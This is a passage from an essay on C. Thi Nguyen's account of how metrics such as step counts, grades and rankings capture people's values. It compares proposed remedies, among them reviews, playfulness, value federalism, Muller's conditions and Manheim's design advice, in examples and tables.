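Nguyen describes the review only briefly, so an example may help. In March, a woman with a desk job writes down why she is buying a step counter. Her back aches by evening, the office stairs leave her breathless, and she feels clumsy. She chooses a target of 8,000 steps a day because she blames the sitting and thinks she can manage that many. Then she marks a date in June for the review.

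Writing the reason down first gives her a standard for judging the step count that is independent of the step counter. In June she asks Nguyen's questions about her mood and her body. She could also ask what she has stopped doing since March, and how she felt about walking on days when she forgot the counter. If those walks seemed wasted, the count has begun to matter for its own sake.

| What she finds in June | Verdict |
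|---|---|
| Her back is better and she likes her walks | Keep the goal and set another date |
| Her back is better, but she has given up swimming and misses it | Change the goal so that a swim counts as a full day |
| She walked 8,000 steps nearly every day and feels no better | Drop the goal and try something else, such as strength training |
| She reached 8,000 on only a few days | Lower the goal, since she still doesn't know whether walking helps |
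| She walked on a sore knee to finish the count | Put the counter away for a month |

Warmer weather or a new chair could also explain why her back is better. She can partly test this by leaving the counter in a drawer for two weeks. If she walks just as much without it, she no longer needs it.

In Mounk's *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, a 2026 podcast interview, Nguyen says it is good for some people to chase a number for a while and then review whether it is still the right target. He says there that the climbing scale served him well for about five years. Harder routes forced him to notice and control his body, which taught him that movement could be beautiful. The scale stopped helping when he stopped improving. A plateau is therefore a natural time for a review, though people who are still improving may be missing something too.

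### Reserving time for what the score omits

People reviewing a metric can draw only on experience they have had, so it helps to set aside some time for what the metric omits. In the earlier model of the climber, paying attention to movement on ten of 100 outings, rather than on one, raised her chance of discovering what is good about movement from 10 to about 65 percent.

In that model, chasing difficulty taught her nothing about movement, which contradicts Nguyen's latest account. If each outing spent on difficulty also has a 1 percent chance of leading to the discovery, her chance of making it is 67 percent with one reserved outing and 86 percent with ten. The reserve still helps, but much less than in the earlier model, because she can now make the discovery while chasing difficulty.

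She also has to guess what the score omits. If she divides the ten outings equally among five possibilities, her chance of discovering any particular one falls to 19 percent. But if all five would reward her equally, she still has a 65 percent chance of discovering at least one. Friends who climb for different reasons can improve her guesses by taking her along and pointing out what they enjoy.

### When the metric grades itself

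A captured person can complete the whole review and learn nothing. In application capture, the walker still says she wants to be healthy, but she uses the step count to decide whether she is. In June she sees that her average has risen from 5,000 to 9,000 steps, concludes that her health has improved, and renews the goal.

She could guard against this by banning any mention of steps from her answers, or by asking a colleague who takes the stairs with her. It also helps to return to a reason older than the metric. In the interview excerpted by Daily Nous, Nguyen recalls that he had given up the money he could have made in law or Silicon Valley, which made sense only if he loved philosophy. Yet he was writing philosophy he hated, a conflict he couldn't have found by looking at the journal ranking.

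People who understand the problem can still fall into it. Nguyen had been working on it for five years, 99% Invisible reports, and still caught himself wanting to reduce his nine-year-old's screen time. Minutes of screen time don't distinguish watching mindless videos from constructing an elaborate building in Minecraft. His own total once shot up because he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad. He could notice the mistake because he knew what he had been reading, but a parent who sees only a child's weekly total doesn't have the information to correct it.

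Some people prefer a constant reminder to a date in the calendar. Mounk describes a high-achieving student whose phone background displayed a question, something like "Is this the game you want to be playing?" It is a good question for someone who already feels uneasy, but less useful for someone who is content to let the metric guide them, because they can honestly answer yes.

The review also fails if the original reason was poor. When Nguyen believed that exercise was for burning calories, even a careful review would have led him to approve of the treadmill. Reviews therefore protect better against value capture than against value collapse.

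### Value federalism

Under Nguyen's value federalism, people use a shared metric for the goals that need one and try to keep it out of the rest of life. Vaccination is one of his examples. If nobody were immune to measles, each infected person would infect about 15 others, so more than 1 − 1/15 of the population, or about 93 percent, must be immune to stop outbreaks from growing. A national target of 95 percent coverage therefore makes sense, and every district has to measure coverage the same way.

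Suppose 19 of 20 equally large districts vaccinate 97 percent of children against measles and the last vaccinates only 57 percent. The national average is 95 percent, but measles can spread easily in the last district. Officials can see from the district figures where the problem is. To find out why parents there refuse the vaccine, a local nurse may need many long conversations that no ministry could standardize. She can work towards the national target and still judge her own work partly by whether families trust her. The metric has too much influence if she starts to see every conversation that doesn't lead to a vaccination as a failure.

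In the interview with Mounk, Nguyen gives two signs that a value is unsuited to large-scale measurement: it takes skill to recognize, or it varies a great deal from case to case. Deaths are easy to recognize, and everyone counts them the same way. Health is different, as the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues, because what counts as a healthy knee depends on what its owner wants. An Olympian may want four years of peak performance, and someone else a lifetime of walking without pain. A metric can also suit one scale and not another. If a nation's average body mass index suddenly jumped by five points, officials would know to investigate, but one person who simply tries to lower her own index may damage her health.

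Federalism is less clear about who decides which level each value belongs to. Vaccination is a fairly easy case, because one family's refusal endangers others. Nguyen doubts that anyone gains much from a single standard of fitness, but a health ministry that pays to treat the effects of inactivity might disagree.

Nguyen also doesn't explain how to keep a goal at its level. A state can go to court when a national government oversteps, but if a student's concern for her grade average starts to govern her friendships, only she can object, and distant employers will keep asking for the average.

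### Taking up a goal and putting it down

Games offer a different model, because players pursue a goal as hard as they can and then drop it. Nguyen learned from his graduate adviser, Barbara Herman, to distinguish a goal from a purpose. When friends meet to play cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun. Someone who loses and still enjoys herself hasn't wasted the evening, but she did have to try to win, because cards are dull if nobody cares about the result. Nguyen calls this striving play, in which people take on the desire to win for the sake of the struggle, and distinguishes it from achievement play, in which they want the win itself.

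People seem to find it easy to use a metric without letting it take over. In *Playing Somebody Else's Game*, Henderson, a reviewer of *The Score*, describes being ruthless in the board game Settlers of Catan and helpful in Pandemic, where the players work together. Both games have completely explicit goals, and neither takes over his life.

Nguyen told Mounk that he had long blamed the harm done by institutional scoring systems on their being "hyper-explicit", and that it took him about a year to realize that games are a precise counterexample. He now thinks the difference is who can change the goal. Friends can agree on a house rule or play something else, and an angler can try for many easy fish one day and a single big one the next. But an institution's metric has to stay the same for everyone to be useful for comparison.

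People can pursue an exact goal playfully as long as they are willing to exchange it for another. Chess players are playing, even though checkmate is about as exact as a goal can be. In the 2022 University of Oslo notice, Nguyen recommended playful and aesthetic attitudes because they avoid being crisp about values, but the better part of his advice is that playful people regard themselves as still finding out what matters.

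Playfulness also helps where the review is weakest. A climber who picks new activities by how well they serve her present goals will tend to pick more training. If she is playful, she may go to a dance class for fun, though her goals give her no reason to. The Panpsycast's *Episode 126, ‘Playfulness Versus Epistemic Traps’ with C. Thi Nguyen* makes a similar point about beliefs, that people who shift perspective for fun come across possibilities that more serious people miss.

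The aesthetic attitude gives people a reason not to accept a ready-made verdict. Riggle, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, explains Nguyen's view that people normally investigate in order to reach true beliefs, but when they appreciate art, they try to reach a good judgement for the sake of the looking and thinking involved. A visitor who copied the correct verdict on a painting from a guidebook would skip the activity that made the judgement worth seeking.

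The philosopher Stacie Friend accepts that appreciation is the purpose but denies that people have to reverse their motives to achieve it, according to the summary of her reply in the Aristotelian Society's *Art as a Shelter from Science*. If she is right, a walker who wants to escape her step count can go out to enjoy the walk without any mental trick.

No study seems to have tested whether playful people resist metrics better than others. Nguyen is an enthusiastic game player, and he still spent years chasing journal rankings.

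### The advice in *The Score*

People often can't set aside their goals at work. Nguyen points out that nothing happens to someone who quits a game, whereas someone who ignores her performance targets may lose her job. He therefore advises keeping some ironic distance from the targets. In 99% Invisible's explanation, a person can want to communicate, need subscribers to do so, and still be willing to give some up. Nguyen told Mounk that he will always have to report his citation counts to administrators, but he can decide whether to take them to heart, treat them as information or laugh at them.

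He also recommends redesigning any metric one controls. He realized he was imposing one on his own students, so he let his technology and design ethics class design its own grading system and assignments. He thought the system they produced was quite good, but he cared more about the argument it provoked over what education and grades are for. This is a teacher's favourable report on his own class, with no comparison group.

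The reader's notes *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen* use the name "the Compromiser" for someone who keeps an ironic distance from metrics, speaking their language at work while keeping her own values separate. The notes compare her to people who hide their beliefs under a repressive government, and describe her position as unstable because she has to work constantly to avoid being captured by the metrics.

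Reviewers have noted that this advice is modest for a book subtitled *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Nguyen's answer to whether people can stop: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here." A reviewer for Mere Orthodoxy found it easy to feel a bit trapped while reading, and saw thinking with games as the way out. Henderson was more enthusiastic and wished he had written the book, though his *Score-Keeping and Convergence* reports that a few members of his reading group thought it unfair to metrics in general.

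Martin, a board game journalist, also thinks Nguyen doesn't distinguish clearly enough between games and metrics. A scoring system is an integral part of a game, whereas people apply metrics to activities that already existed. A list of countries by national product becomes a contest only when somebody treats it as one. Martin advises noticing this and ignoring the number where possible, and he stayed off most social media when he started his own site. But he concedes that colleges will look at his son's grade average whatever he thinks of grades. His advice therefore works best for metrics without consequences, such as a hobbyist's step count, which are also the clearest cases of capture.

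Nguyen and Martin also disagree about whether a whole community can live comfortably with a ranking. Nguyen ends the book by praising BoardGameGeek, a website where people rate games from 1 to 10 and write reviews. He thinks most serious users pay little attention to the overall ranking. Martin strongly disagrees. He cites the many messages he has received from users, and notes that publishers print a game's rank in their advertisements. Neither offers a survey. People who write to complain about a ranking are probably unusual, but publishers wouldn't advertise a rank they thought buyers ignored.

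### Muller's conditions

Organizations have to worry about gaming as well as capture. Nguyen gives the example of New York's police, a story he admits he learned from the television drama *The Wire*. In his telling, clear figures for arrests and closed cases at first exposed corruption and bias. Then officers learned to discourage people from reporting crimes and to write speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once.

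The historian Jerry Muller ends *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) with a checklist for organizations considering a new measure. He asks what the information is for, whether it is worth the cost of collecting, and who developed the measure. Measurement is less reliable for people than for inanimate things because people can react to it. He thinks metrics work best when the people doing the work help create them and use them to diagnose problems, and worst when managers attach large rewards or penalties to them. A surgeon who knows that his patients' death rate will affect his career has a reason to turn away the sickest patients, but one who sees the figure privately can use it to find out what is going wrong.

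One of Muller's main examples is a Michigan project to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. Staff followed a short checklist and received regular figures on their own unit's infections. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within about 18 months. The project had no control group, and the checklist may have mattered more than the figures. When England ran a similar programme, infections were already falling in units that had yet to join. The Michigan result shows that an organization can use a metric without obvious harm, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from following Muller's conditions.

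### Several measures and written reports

A common suggestion is to use several measures together with a written account. Mounk observes that American recommendation letters already combine a score with a written account. The writer describes the student at length, then adds a coded phrase, such as "strongly recommend" or "enthusiastically recommend", which works as a score. Nguyen says he often uses the phrase to sort applicants roughly at first, then ignores it and reads the description when he has to decide.

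Other systems separate the score from the text. Film critics often put their rating at the end so that people will read the review first, but the website Rotten Tomatoes reduces each review to good or bad and publishes the percentage that are good. The Human Development Index became separated from its long report in much the same way. An organization that writes a careful report therefore also has to make sure that whoever makes the decision has read it, perhaps by requiring them to justify the decision by referring to something in the text.

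Two conflicting standards might keep people more curious than one standard with qualifications. The reader's notes on *The Score* mention a cookbook by Julia Child and Jacques Pépin, who disagree about how to scramble eggs and give both recipes. Each recipe is explicit, but a cook who sees both can hardly think that either is the only way to make good eggs. A school could similarly ask two teachers with different ideas of good writing to judge the same essay, as long as it didn't average their marks.

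### Manheim's advice on design

David Manheim, whose work on Goodhart's law came up earlier, argues that designers of a metric should choose something close to the real goal and stop people from exploiting the gap that remains. He suggests thinking through how people might game a metric before introducing it. His other strategies include combining different measures, keeping some secret, choosing among them at random, and settling the exact criteria only after the work is done.

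Suppose a school has 100 extra hours to divide among ten subjects, and inspectors will test one of them. If the inspectors announce which one in advance, a school that cares only about the result will spend all 100 hours on it. If they choose at random on the day, and the first hours spent on a subject help more than later ones, the school does best by spending ten hours on each. But random choice protects only what the designers thought to list, so a choir that isn't among the ten subjects still gets no time.

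Secrecy and late criteria also have political drawbacks. Outsiders could challenge the US Army Corps of Engineers over its dams because it had to publish its figures, but people can't challenge a formula they haven't seen. An employer who sets the criteria after the work is done can choose ones that favor his friends.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best evidence comes from the experiments on surrogation, or mistaking a measure for the strategy it represents. Choosing the strategy protected managers from this mistake, but only deliberating about it did not. Employees who discuss a metric in a workplace review but have no power to change it may therefore go on thinking in its terms. The finding about choice gives some support to Nguyen's grading experiment, though the managers chose a strategy, while his students designed the measure itself. People who design a metric might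 even become more attached to it.

Explaining decisions in words also reduced surrogation, as did paying managers on several measures. Almost any employee can explain decisions this way without permission. The walker's review is similar if she has to answer in sentences that don't mention steps.

The experiments on numbers and choice suggest an easy remedy for one-off decisions: put numbers on everything being compared or on nothing. A department comparing one candidate's citations with another's originality could describe both in words. It could also score originality out of ten, but that would create a new metric that might take over in turn.

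None of these tests examined whether a remedy helped people discover something a metric left out. The table compares the proposals by the problem each is likely to help with, so the last column is based only on argument.

| Proposal | Gaming | Capture | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Little help | Helps if the questions are older than the metric | Little help without new experience |
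| Reserved time | No help | Some help | Most direct help |
| Value federalism | No help | Helps if people can keep the goal at its level | Some help, through activities nobody scores |
| Playful attitude | Some help, since cheating spoils the struggle | Helps if the person can put the goal down | Helps if she tries other goals |
| Muller's conditions | Helps by lowering the stakes | Some help | Little help |
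| Several measures with written reports | Some help | Some help | Helps only if people read the reports |
| Secret or random measures | Most direct help | Secrecy may help, since people can't adopt a number they don't know | No help |

The remedies can also conflict. A hospital that hides its formula to prevent gaming also prevents its nurses from pointing out what the formula omits. If it publishes the formula and invites them to revise it every year, they can correct it, but they will also know how to raise their score. Muller's advice not to tie pay to the metric makes this choice easier, because nurses who aren't paid more for a higher score have little reason to cheat, so the hospital can safely show them the formula.
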